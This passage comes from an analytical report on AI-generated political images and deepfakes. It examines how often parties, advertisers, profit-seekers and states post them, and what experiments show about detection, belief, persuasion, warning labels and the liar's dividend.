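Overall, the right posted AI-generated images at almost two and a half times the left's rate. On X alone, it was one and a half times the left's rate, and on Bluesky the two rates were nearly equal. About 57% of the left's image posts were on Bluesky, where AI-generated images were rarer for everyone, while 94% of the right's were on X.

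If the left used the same mix of platforms as the right but kept its own rate on each one, its overall rate would be about 6.2% instead of 3.9%. Its gap with the right would shrink from 5.4 percentage points to 3.0, so by this estimate the choice of platform accounts for a bit over two fifths of the gap.

The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance, but it depends on how the researchers assigned political leanings. A language model, Llama 3.3, classified each author as left-leaning, right-leaning or unknown based on the author's five most recent posts. The team checked 200 authors by hand and found the labels accurate. But five posts often contained no political clue, and about a third of the image posts on X came from authors classified as unknown. That group had the same rate as the left. If it consists mostly of conservatives, the true gap on X is smaller than the measured one.

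The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people, so a few dozen heavy posters could account for much of the right's higher rate. The paper doesn't give the share of accounts on each side that posted at least one AI-generated image.

The German party count and the Dutch local count from Lelystad, both described earlier, show a similar pattern, with a single right-wing party dominating each.

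### Birds, deer and toads in Taiwan

In May 2024, more than 100,000 people demonstrated in Taipei against a plan to expand the legislature's powers. The opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, controlled the legislature, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* covers 62,321 posts, up to June 2025, about this movement and the recall campaign that followed.

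The movement's name, "Qingniao" (bluebird), is a pun on Qingdao East Road, where the first protest took place. Meta had announced that February that it would show people less political content, and activists hoped the pun would get past its filters. The Mandarin for "East Road" also sounds like "winter deer". Supporters then used AI tools to turn the puns into pictures, such as a cross between a blue bird and a deer, and a whale curled around the island.

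Opponents of the DPP also made AI images of animals. One nickname for President Lai Ching-te plays on a word for toad, and AI-generated toads and goblins became standard insults for the party. The study calls this "cute toxicity", because a cute picture softens an attack that would look ugly in words. It lists ten animals and plants that recurred in the protest posts, of which six stood for a party or its supporters and four were attacks.

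All of these pictures work as badges even if nobody mistakes them for photographs, much like the flags and heroic portraits in the far-right German groups described earlier. Here, though, both a mass protest movement and its opponents used them. Taiwan's parties divide mainly over national identity and relations with China, so the case doesn't fit the left-right comparisons from Canada and the US. The study also doesn't report what share of its 21,572 images were AI-generated, and GPT-4o, which labeled them, might well count a hand-drawn cartoon bird as AI-generated.

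### Campaigns and advertisers

Politicians and parties are the easiest source to study because they post under their own names. The counts given earlier for candidates and parties cover free social media posts, and paid advertising has grown much faster. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, has kept a list of 2026 midterm ads made at least partly with AI. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the counts for May and September, and its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the October total. The post-election figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short item based on reporting by Poynter.

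| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% |
| To October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

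The 90% in the last row is probably a share of spending, although Deck presents it as a share of ads. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% after October 11, the researchers would have had to find about 200 more ads, all Republican. That is nearly as many as they had found in the campaign until then.

Republicans were also spending more on advertising overall, but not nearly enough to explain an 88% share. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, they accounted for $267 million of the $463 million spent on behalf of the two parties, or 58%. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans see the technology more favorably and that their voters are less likely to object to it.

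These dollar figures measure how much campaigns paid to run the ads, so an ad counts in full even if AI supplied only one shot of a handshake that would otherwise have come from a stock library. The published totals don't separate such ads from deepfakes in the narrow sense. For example, an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave.

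The list is incomplete. The researchers found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers, a commercial ad tracker and their staff's suspicions. All four methods would miss a well-made AI background. Of the ads they had found by September, 69% carried no disclaimer. Controversial ads that made the news were easier to find, so attack ads may also be overrepresented on the list.

Even $137 million is a small part of the total. Advertisers spent more than three times as much on Senate races alone in the two weeks up to October 11.

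### Accounts that post for money

Many accounts hide who runs them, so researchers can only guess at their motives. The 92 far-right German accounts and the 297 Indian ones described earlier posted partisan content, but some may also have earned money from it. Among the 128 US superspreaders, the 40 without a clear political leaning could be sincere hobbyists, people selling something or people trying to build an audience.

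The financial incentive is well documented. X shares revenue with users according to how many people see their posts, and Brookings argues that this directly rewards sensational content. Livernoche and colleagues note that DiResta and Goldstein described Facebook pages that mass-produce eye-catching AI-generated images to gain followers and income. The people who run such pages don't need to care who wins an election, and can switch to pictures of a candidate when those draw more views than other subjects.

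BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found creators making money from AI-generated videos of the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators monetise synthetic conflict content* (2026). The team put the combined views of AI-generated war videos and fake satellite images in the hundreds of millions, though that total includes videos from people with other motives.

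A fake image or video can also pass from one kind of source to another. During the earlier Israel-Iran war of June 2025, somebody took a video from an Arabic TikTok account that regularly made AI-generated "fantasy destruction" scenes and posted it as breaking news of "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". EDMO found that Iranian news outlets, including Fars News, then published a compilation of Tel Aviv "before and after" the war in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated. Researchers counting by source would classify the same kind of clip as entertainment, partisan rumor or national media, depending on which copy they found.

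### States and invented personas

State-linked networks often build a following before they spread images. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to PolitiFact. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the hub, says operators create each account by hand, settle into an online community and later use the influence they gain there.

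Some of these accounts claimed to be Scottish, English or Irish, and until February 2026 they posted in favor of Scottish independence or Irish reunification and against the Labour government and the royal family. The Jerusalem Post reports that 24 hours after the war began, the network switched to Iranian propaganda, including an AI-generated image that supposedly showed a wrecked American base in the Middle East. AI-generated images seem to have been a small part of a campaign that had focused on building believable personas.

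Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports much larger numbers for the first week of the war: tens of thousands of inauthentic accounts pushing pro-Iran content, more than 37,000 pieces of "AI-generated or manipulated narratives", and over 145 million views. TikTok accounted for about 72% of the reach. Cyabra sells disinformation monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in large numbers, and "narratives" could cover text as well as pictures. The average is fewer than 4,000 views per piece, which is low for a supposedly dominant campaign, although a few videos probably drew most of the views.

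Other state-linked material is not meant to look real. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* describes AI-generated LEGO animations of Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu by the Revayat-e Fath Institute, a media body linked to the Iranian state. Iranian television broadcast several of them before they spread on X and TikTok.

Parties, profit-seekers and governments all post AI-generated political images, but these counts can't be used to estimate what share comes from each. None of them takes a random sample of such images and sorts it by who posted each one.

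### One week in August 2024

If people make AI-generated images to influence political events, posting should rise around those events. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) tested this for the 2024 US election in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They gathered 231 deepfakes (169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips) posted between May and December from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, fact-checkers' sites and Google Alerts for the word "deepfake". They then compared the posting dates with the dates of 21 campaign events, such as debates, conventions and the attempts on Trump's life.

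They defined a spike as a day with at least ten deepfakes, which is about two standard deviations above the daily average of 0.87. There were six:

| Date in August 2024 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes posted | 17 | 27 | 27 | 50 | 13 | 15 |

These six days account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes, or nearly two thirds. The team found that deepfake activity correlated most strongly with events four days later, at 0.21, and only weakly and negatively with events that had just happened. They suggest that people post deepfakes in anticipation of events, and advise platforms to be especially watchful three to seven days before an event.

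That advice rests almost entirely on one week. The study dates the opening of the Democratic convention to August 21 and Kamala Harris's acceptance speech to August 22. August 17 and 18, which had 77 deepfakes between them, fall four days before those dates. Those two days alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20. But the convention actually opened on August 19, so the biggest spike came a day before it and two of the six spikes came during it.

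The release of a new version of Grok explains the first spike at least as well as the Democratic convention does. It reached X's paying users around August 13, the day before the spike, and people immediately tested its limits with images of famous people. Elon Musk, X's owner, appears in 38 of the 231 deepfakes, nearly twice as many as Joe Biden, which is easier to explain by a new tool on X than by the convention. News stories about the tool probably also included striking examples from that week, which the researchers' Google Alerts could have picked up.

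There is little evidence of anticipation in the rest of the campaign. There was no significant rise before the presidential debate on September 10 or the vice-presidential debate on October 1, although both debates were scheduled well in advance and drew huge audiences. Some of the statistically significant increases are tiny, and the one for the NATO summit in July appears to rest on a single deepfake.

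The team also found that deepfakes from the week before an event averaged 34,193 likes, about twice the average of 16,740 for others. Differences in views, reposts, comments and saves were not statistically significant. The comparison group includes November and December, when the election was over and fewer people were likely to be interested in deepfakes of Harris. A few very popular posts also distort the averages. On July 21, the day Biden withdrew, the average reached 79.9 million views.

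More of the deepfakes show only Republicans (51.5%) than only Democrats (35.5%). The study describes the people shown as "targeted", even when the image is a supporter's flattering portrait of Trump, so the figures don't show which side made more fakes.

A better test would use every image posted during the campaign, not a collection of notable fakes. Chen and colleagues' data from X covers July to September 2024, including the crucial week, and has daily totals from which to calculate the AI-generated share. They saw spikes and dips in that share but didn't test whether these matched campaign events.

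### The Iran war

The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 produced the most widely reported surge so far. By March 4, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought it might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Researchers quoted in Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) said the volume was far greater than in any earlier conflict. In two weeks, The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war, including explosions that never happened and protests by soldiers who don't exist (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*).

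These reports are hard to turn into a measurement. The 110 items are fewer than the 149 that Postiglione and colleagues collected for six days of a US election campaign, but that doesn't mean the war produced fewer fakes. Both counts depend on how long people searched and what they considered worth recording, and neither is given as a share of all images. The number of real pictures of the war must have risen steeply too, so the AI-generated share could have stayed the same while the number of fakes multiplied.

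Fact-checkers' monthly totals can be used to calculate the share of checks about a crisis, but limited staff time keeps those totals nearly constant. In March 2026, 34 organisations in the European network published 1,690 fact checks, of which 665 (39%) were about the war, according to EDMO (2026). In January, the same number of organisations had published 1,633. The total rose by only about 3%, so checks about the war mostly replaced checks on other subjects. These figures show how much of fact-checkers' work a crisis can take up, but not how much the number of false claims grew.

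Brookings suggests, plausibly, that wars have this effect because people want information immediately and false content fills the gap until reliable reports arrive. Real footage may be scarce or slow to verify, while an AI-generated image of an explosion takes a minute to make. A scheduled debate leaves no such gap because everyone can watch it live, which would also explain why Postiglione and colleagues found no rise before the debates.

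AI-generated content in the European fact checks fell in April. EDMO (2026) offers two possible reasons: the month had no new crisis comparable to those of the previous three months, and OpenAI had discontinued its Sora video app. As in August 2024, the news and the tools changed at almost the same time, so the monthly counts can't separate their effects. A major crisis in a month when no popular generator appears or disappears would be a much better test, especially if researchers were already collecting a random sample of posts when it began.

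## Do these images deceive or persuade people?

An AI-generated image can make people believe something false, change their opinion of a person or issue, or both. People often fail to recognize realistic AI-generated images, and fake videos have damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who doubted the footage. But many popular political images are made with little effort to look like photographs, and people may share AI-generated images knowing they are fake or not caring whether they are.

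### Telling AI-generated images from photographs

In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images from a set of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half were AI-generated and half were real photographs, balanced between pro-Democratic and pro-Republican images. Participants correctly identified 81.8% of the AI-generated images but only 64.1% of the photographs, because they tended to suspect AI, labeling 58.8% of all the images AI-generated. They often dismissed real photographs as AI-generated when the photographs conflicted with their political views.

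AI-generated images make up a much smaller share of most feeds than of this test. If 80 of every 1,000 images were AI-generated, people with these error rates would correctly suspect about 65 of them and wrongly suspect about 330 of the 920 real ones. People are probably less suspicious when nobody has asked them to look for AI, but they would then miss more of the AI-generated images.

How well people recognize AI-generated images depends heavily on the subject. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group recognized 58% of AI-generated everyday scenes, while another recognized only 40% of AI-generated pictures of subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Both groups were right about roughly 80% of the real photographs. The gap may exist because few people know what a bombed street should look like. After seeing some examples, people recognized 56%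 of the AI-generated images, up from 42%.

Accuracy was much higher in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a web experiment that ran from August 2025 to January 2026. The 1,664 participants judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated and were right 85.2% of the time. Two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-generated, so always answering "AI" would have scored about 67%. Portraits from ChatGPT were harder to recognize than those from Google's Imagen 3. Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among phone users and two among computer users.

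By contrast, accuracy was only 54% in Pavão's test, described earlier, which deliberately used difficult pictures. The choice of pictures can easily produce a gap this large. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the share of people who recognized an AI-generated image ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on the image.

An older quiz by Microsoft researchers had far more players. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 287,000 judgments that 12,500 players made during one week in August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time. The three pictures they misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of players recognized a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as genuine, perhaps because of its unusual light and a helicopter's seemingly frozen rotor blades. Players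 were right less than half the time about real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object or area.

The table shows the experiments with separate results available for AI-generated and real pictures. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the quiz's totals.

| Experiment | Pictures | AI-generated pictures recognized | Real pictures recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* | Political images from social media | 82% | 64% |
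| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | War, disasters, politics and similar subjects | 40% | 79% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 58% | 80% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Pictures of people | 76% | 74% |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed subjects, 2024 | 63% | About 60% |

The first two rows give conflicting results for political pictures, perhaps because many political images on social media are obviously artificial. People who are good at spotting those could still be fooled by a realistic picture of an explosion.

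Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many of those who saw the real photograph believed it was AI-generated.

### Believing the claim

Someone may mistake a fake image for a real photograph but reject the claim that comes with it, or recognize that the image is fake and still believe the claim.

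Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, measured whether people believed the story. They took photograph-like images from a Reddit forum for Midjourney pictures and wrote matching false headlines about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. They avoided politics so that political loyalties wouldn't affect the answers. The 212 American participants rated 20 of these pairs and 20 real photographs with true headlines.

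On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief was 4.14 for the false headlines and 4.81 for the true ones, so people barely told them apart. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point a participant gave its picture for realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point they gave it for how strongly it supported the headline.

This doesn't prove that realism caused the belief, because people who already found a story plausible may have rated its picture as more realistic. The experiment also had no group that saw the headlines without pictures, so it can't show how much the pictures added to belief. A separate group of 150 people, who hadn't first rated the pictures, believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41), which suggests that looking closely at a picture makes people a little less likely to believe a false headline.

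Telling people that a headline was false cut their average belief in it to 2.13, and the correction worked about equally well for realistic and unrealistic pictures. But the researchers asked participants to answer using the information they had just received, so the drop partly shows that they had read the correction.

For posts that people really shared, the best evidence on believability comes from the X posts with published Community Notes. Drolsbach and colleagues had the language model Gemma 3 rate how plausible each post would seem to a general audience and how much damage it could do:

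| Rating | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| High believability | About 6% | About 6% |
| Low harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| High harm | About 5% | About 5% |

Three human coders checked these ratings with paired comparisons, as they had for the AI-generated labels, and mostly agreed with the model. But the study did not survey the audience, and the model's input indicated that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered its believability ratings.

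The ratings imply that roughly 380 of the AI-generated posts were highly believable, compared with about 4,460 of the others. Among flagged posts, convincing misinformation made without AI was nearly 12 times as common as the AI-generated kind. The most convincing AI-generated images could be missing from this sample because nobody flagged them.

### Changing opinions

Most experiments on persuasion use videos, which combine a face, a voice and a spoken claim. A still picture may have a weaker effect.

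*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated video of a woman who said she had seen a local politician driving the car, while a control group saw no video. Some viewers first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was probably false.

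People who watched the video thought the politician was more likely to be guilty than the control group did, even if they had seen the warning. Based on the published statistics, the warning reduced ratings of guilt by about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the first experiment and about half of one in the second. The second experiment also tested a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With both the warning and this voiceover, about half of the video's effect remained, leaving ratings of guilt roughly one standard deviation above the control group's.

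These effects are large, but the control group never heard the accusation. A written statement from the same witness might also have made the politician look guilty. The experiments therefore show that people use a fake accusation when judging a case. They don't show that video is more persuasive than text.

*Let's Get Reel* compared AI-generated video with text, using the video openly as survey material about foreign policy. The video changed people's policy preferences no more than a long text did, and slightly less than text with images. All three had more effect than a short text, so detail may matter more than format. A deceptive video could have a different effect, because viewers may take it as evidence that something happened.

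Earlier experiments found the same lasting influence after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three, with data from 2022 to 2024. In the second, 275 Americans rated the guilt of a fictional official on a scale from −3 to 3. Some watched a deepfake in which the official admitted taking a bribe, and a control group watched a version with the confession obscured:

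| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control video | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. The remaining difference from the control group was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment, which had 175 people. Even people who accepted that the video was fake rated the official as more guilty than the control group did.

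The invented setting may exaggerate this effect. Participants knew nothing else about the official, whereas voters usually know more about a real candidate and can see the candidate's denial. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that used deepfakes of real politicians. More than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands took part. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate politician, Sybrand Buma, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought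 worse of the two politicians afterwards. The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly.

Fact-checks made people more doubtful about the videos without repairing the politicians' reputations. But the damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and the deepfakes did not change people's broader political beliefs. Both videos showed a politician saying something wildly out of character. A subtler fake might therefore be more believable, but it would also give viewers less reason to change their minds.

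### What AI labels change

Labels on still images have weaker effects than the long warnings in the video experiments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and later rated the claim the image implied.

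In the first experiment, labeling an image only as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. Labeling the image as manipulated had about twice the effect (0.27). In the second experiment, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

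The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or reply to the post. Across all the labels, the intention to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. These are survey answers, so actual sharing could differ. Every group saw a post before answering, so it is unclear whether a label removed all of an image's influence or only part of it.

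Two experiments in *It Works When It Works* found that labels had even less effect on belief. Labeling political images made people think humans had contributed less to making them, even when the images weren't AI-generated. But it didn't change how true people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them. These results may differ from the earlier ones because the studies used different kinds of images. Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, whereas an AI label on an obvious political cartoon doesn't indicate whether its message is true.

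The second of these experiments also tested whether labeling some images makes unlabeled ones look real. The labels did this to some extent, but they also made people more suspicious, and the two effects nearly canceled out. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, labeling AI-written political messages as such did not make them less persuasive, according to PsyPost.

### A child, a puppy and a hurricane

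After Hurricane Helene struck the US in 2024, people shared a picture of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat. Some posts of the picture received millions of views on X, and many Republicans used it to criticize the Biden administration's response. Other users pointed out malformed limbs and blurry areas, and a Community Note labeled it as probably AI-generated. *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024) describes what happened next.

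Senator Mike Lee of Utah and some others deleted their posts. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers up and wrote that she didn't know where the picture came from and "honestly, it doesn't matter". She saw it as a symbol of what people were going through.

The two reactions show why view counts don't measure how many people an image fooled. Lee deleted the picture, which suggests that its origin mattered to him. For Kremer, the picture expressed sympathy for the victims and anger at the government, and a correction about its origin didn't change either feeling.

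Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, told Huo that people use such images to signal support for a candidate, much as fans do for a celebrity. Campaigns can then repost the images and seem in on the joke. After Trump repeated false claims that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, supporters posted many AI-generated pictures on X of him cuddling cats and ducks. These pictures could show support for Trump even if nobody believed they were real.

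A count from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database fits this view. Wack and colleagues sorted their 2024 election sample by whether each item was realistic and whether it flattered its subject:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

In the sample, 30 items were unrealistic and flattering, and only 8 were realistic and negative. The team gives the sample size as 70, but the percentages match 69. Some of the flattering items used P'Nut, a pet squirrel whose killing by the authorities had become a symbol of government overreach, to rally support for Trump. Newer AI tools were no more likely than older editing methods to have been used for the realistic negative items.

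With so few items, the share of realistic attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%, allowing for sampling error alone. The database also isn't a random sample of political images, and it can't include fakes that nobody recognized. Still, it is reasonable evidence that deceptive attacks were a minority of the deepfakes people noticed.

Unrealistic images may still influence people. Ara Merjian, an art historian at New York University, told Huo that a comic of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump wouldn't have caused a scandal, but an AI-generated picture did because of its passing resemblance to her. The Pelosi and Buma videos also changed feelings about politicians without convincing most viewers. Those videos imitated real speeches and weren't obvious jokes, so it is unclear whether a picture of a candidate as a film villain has the same effect.

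### Are the fears exaggerated?

Experts are very concerned about political deepfake videos, though their ratings don't measure actual harm. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts gave these videos an average of 6.31 on a seven-point scale of concern. Across all subjects, AI-generated images averaged 5.74 and text 5.57.

One reason to think such fears are exaggerated is that convincing fakes seem to be rare. Most of the deepfakes in the US sample were unrealistic, and most flagged AI-generated posts on X got low believability ratings. In Canada, AI-generated images as a whole drew only a small share of views. The experiments also give this view some support, since the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes had mostly temporary effects and did not change people's broader beliefs.

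Writing about Canada, Livernoche and colleagues argue that one realistic fake at a tense moment could do more damage than thousands of jokes, so averages are the wrong test. Realistic fabricated images were rare there but drew more attention than most other political categories of AI-generated images. People's poor recognition of fake war and disaster scenes supports this argument, as does the link between realism and belief in false headlines. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon also moved share prices in 2023, though only briefly.

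If the damage to a politician's reputation fades within a week, a deepfake released a month before an election should have little effect on the result. One released the day before could still affect voters when they go to the polls, and a denial would have less time to reach them.

The size of such an effect on votes is unknown, because these experiments measured ratings, beliefs and policy preferences. If a fake reached 100,000 people in an election with a million voters, and 1% of them switched from one leading candidate to the other, the 1,000 switched votes would change the margin by 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race, and the assumed 1% could be far too high for voters who have known the candidates for years.

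## Do they damage trust and public debate?

AI-generated images could harm public debate even if they persuade nobody. People might stop trusting real photographs, and politicians might dismiss real evidence as fake. Hateful pictures could drive their targets out of public life, and fakes of every kind take up fact-checkers' time. Experiments partly support the first two fears. The evidence on hateful pictures is mostly examples and view counts, which can't show how the pictures affected their targets.

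### Doubt about real pictures

People who know that fakes are common and hard to recognize have some reason to doubt every picture. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested this on about 2,000 British adults, using the spoof video of Barack Obama described earlier. People who saw a deceptive version were more likely to feel unsure about it than to believe it, and those who felt unsure had less trust in news on social media. Although the researchers assigned the videos at random, the link between uncertainty and distrust could run the other way, because people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to feel unsure.

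Warnings about deepfakes can also cause doubt. In two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and didn't help them recognize fake ones.

A warning that lowers belief in fake and real images equally does more harm than good when most images are real. If it lowered belief in both by ten percentage points, someone viewing a feed with 80 fake and 920 real images would believe 8 fewer fake images and 92 fewer real ones.

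The best evidence on still images comes from the experiments described earlier, in which people mistook more than a third of real political photographs for AI-generated ones and many readers doubted a news agency's picture. These results show that people doubt real photographs, but they don't show whether that doubt has grown or whether seeing AI-generated images causes it.

Surveys have the same limitation. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to CNS Maryland's *Experts Warn of Future Campaigns Made Fake Thanks to AI* (2026). Given how people perform in detection tests, these respondents may be judging their abilities accurately rather than losing trust.

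Some of the damage may come from talk about disinformation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, which found that alarming messages about disinformation made Americans less satisfied with democracy and more willing to restrict speech. Exaggerated reports about deepfakes could have similar effects.

Suspicion of AI can also distract people from miscaptioned pictures. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) gives the example of a real photograph of a fire in the Amazon captioned as Los Angeles. A viewer who checks only whether the photograph is AI-generated will accept the false caption.

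### The liar's dividend

If people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In *Experts Warn of Political Campaigns Made Fake by AI* (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026), Loreben Tuquero of PolitiFact advises people to be wary when officials say that a photo or video is AI-generated.

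The main test is *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals or gaffes involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version suggested that nobody could know what was true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

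Both strategies raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They were largely ineffective when participants had seen video of it. The false denials also didn't reduce general trust in the media, so a politician can apparently benefit from them without making people more distrustful overall.

The result for video may be out of date because the team collected its data before Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out, and denials that seemed absurd then might now be plausible. The experiments also compared only text with video, so they don't show how well a denial works against a photograph. The result for text doesn't depend on AI, since politicians were calling written reports "fake news" long before anyone could generate a convincing picture.

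In a well-known denial in September 2025, Donald Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House was probably AI-generated, although an official had already explained that a contractor was doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The case shows a president using the excuse, but not whether it worked. To measure the benefit of the denial, researchers would need to know how much support Trump would have lost by accepting that the video was real, and he would probably have lost none.

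Chatbots and detectors can make such a denial easier. In a trial by Full Fact (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. No politician benefited from this mistake, but someone facing an embarrassing photograph could ask several tools about it and publish only the answer that wrongly called it fake.

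### Mockery and hateful pictures

Repeated mockery might make contempt for a group or a politician seem normal, and abuse might persuade its targets to stop speaking in public. In January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Opponents of the immigration agency ICE have shared AI "unmaskings" of masked officers. A generator has to invent the hidden part of a face, so such a picture could direct anger at a stranger who resembles it.

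The best-documented case of abuse in the UK study involves Arsen Ostrovsky, a Jewish man injured in the mass shooting at Bondi Beach, Australia, in December 2025. An AI-generated image showed someone resembling Ostrovsky smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse, threats, and accusations that he had staged his injuries. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that the image could have triggered abuse serious enough to affect his health, but found no evidence that it had.

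The replies are stronger evidence than a view count because they show what some people did after seeing the picture. But it isn't clear how many would have abused Ostrovsky anyway, since conspiracy theorists have accused victims of other shootings of being actors without an AI-generated image.

Claims about whole populations are harder to test. From November 2025, AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or deserting spread on TikTok and YouTube, some with millions of views. For GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), AFP's fact-checkers examined more than 70 accounts that shared such videos and images in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Experts they interviewed said the videos were meant to weaken Ukrainian morale and foreign support. That is a reasonable reading of the content, but the fact-checkers didn't measure morale or support. Some of the people posting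 the videos may simply have wanted money from the views.

Harassment figures don't settle the question either. In an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that about 30% of US election officials have consistently reported threats, abuse or harassment. Norden blames false claims about elections and thinks AI contributes, but the survey behind this figure doesn't trace the threats to AI-generated images. If such images were a major cause, one might expect the share to have risen as they became more common, but Norden describes it as steady.

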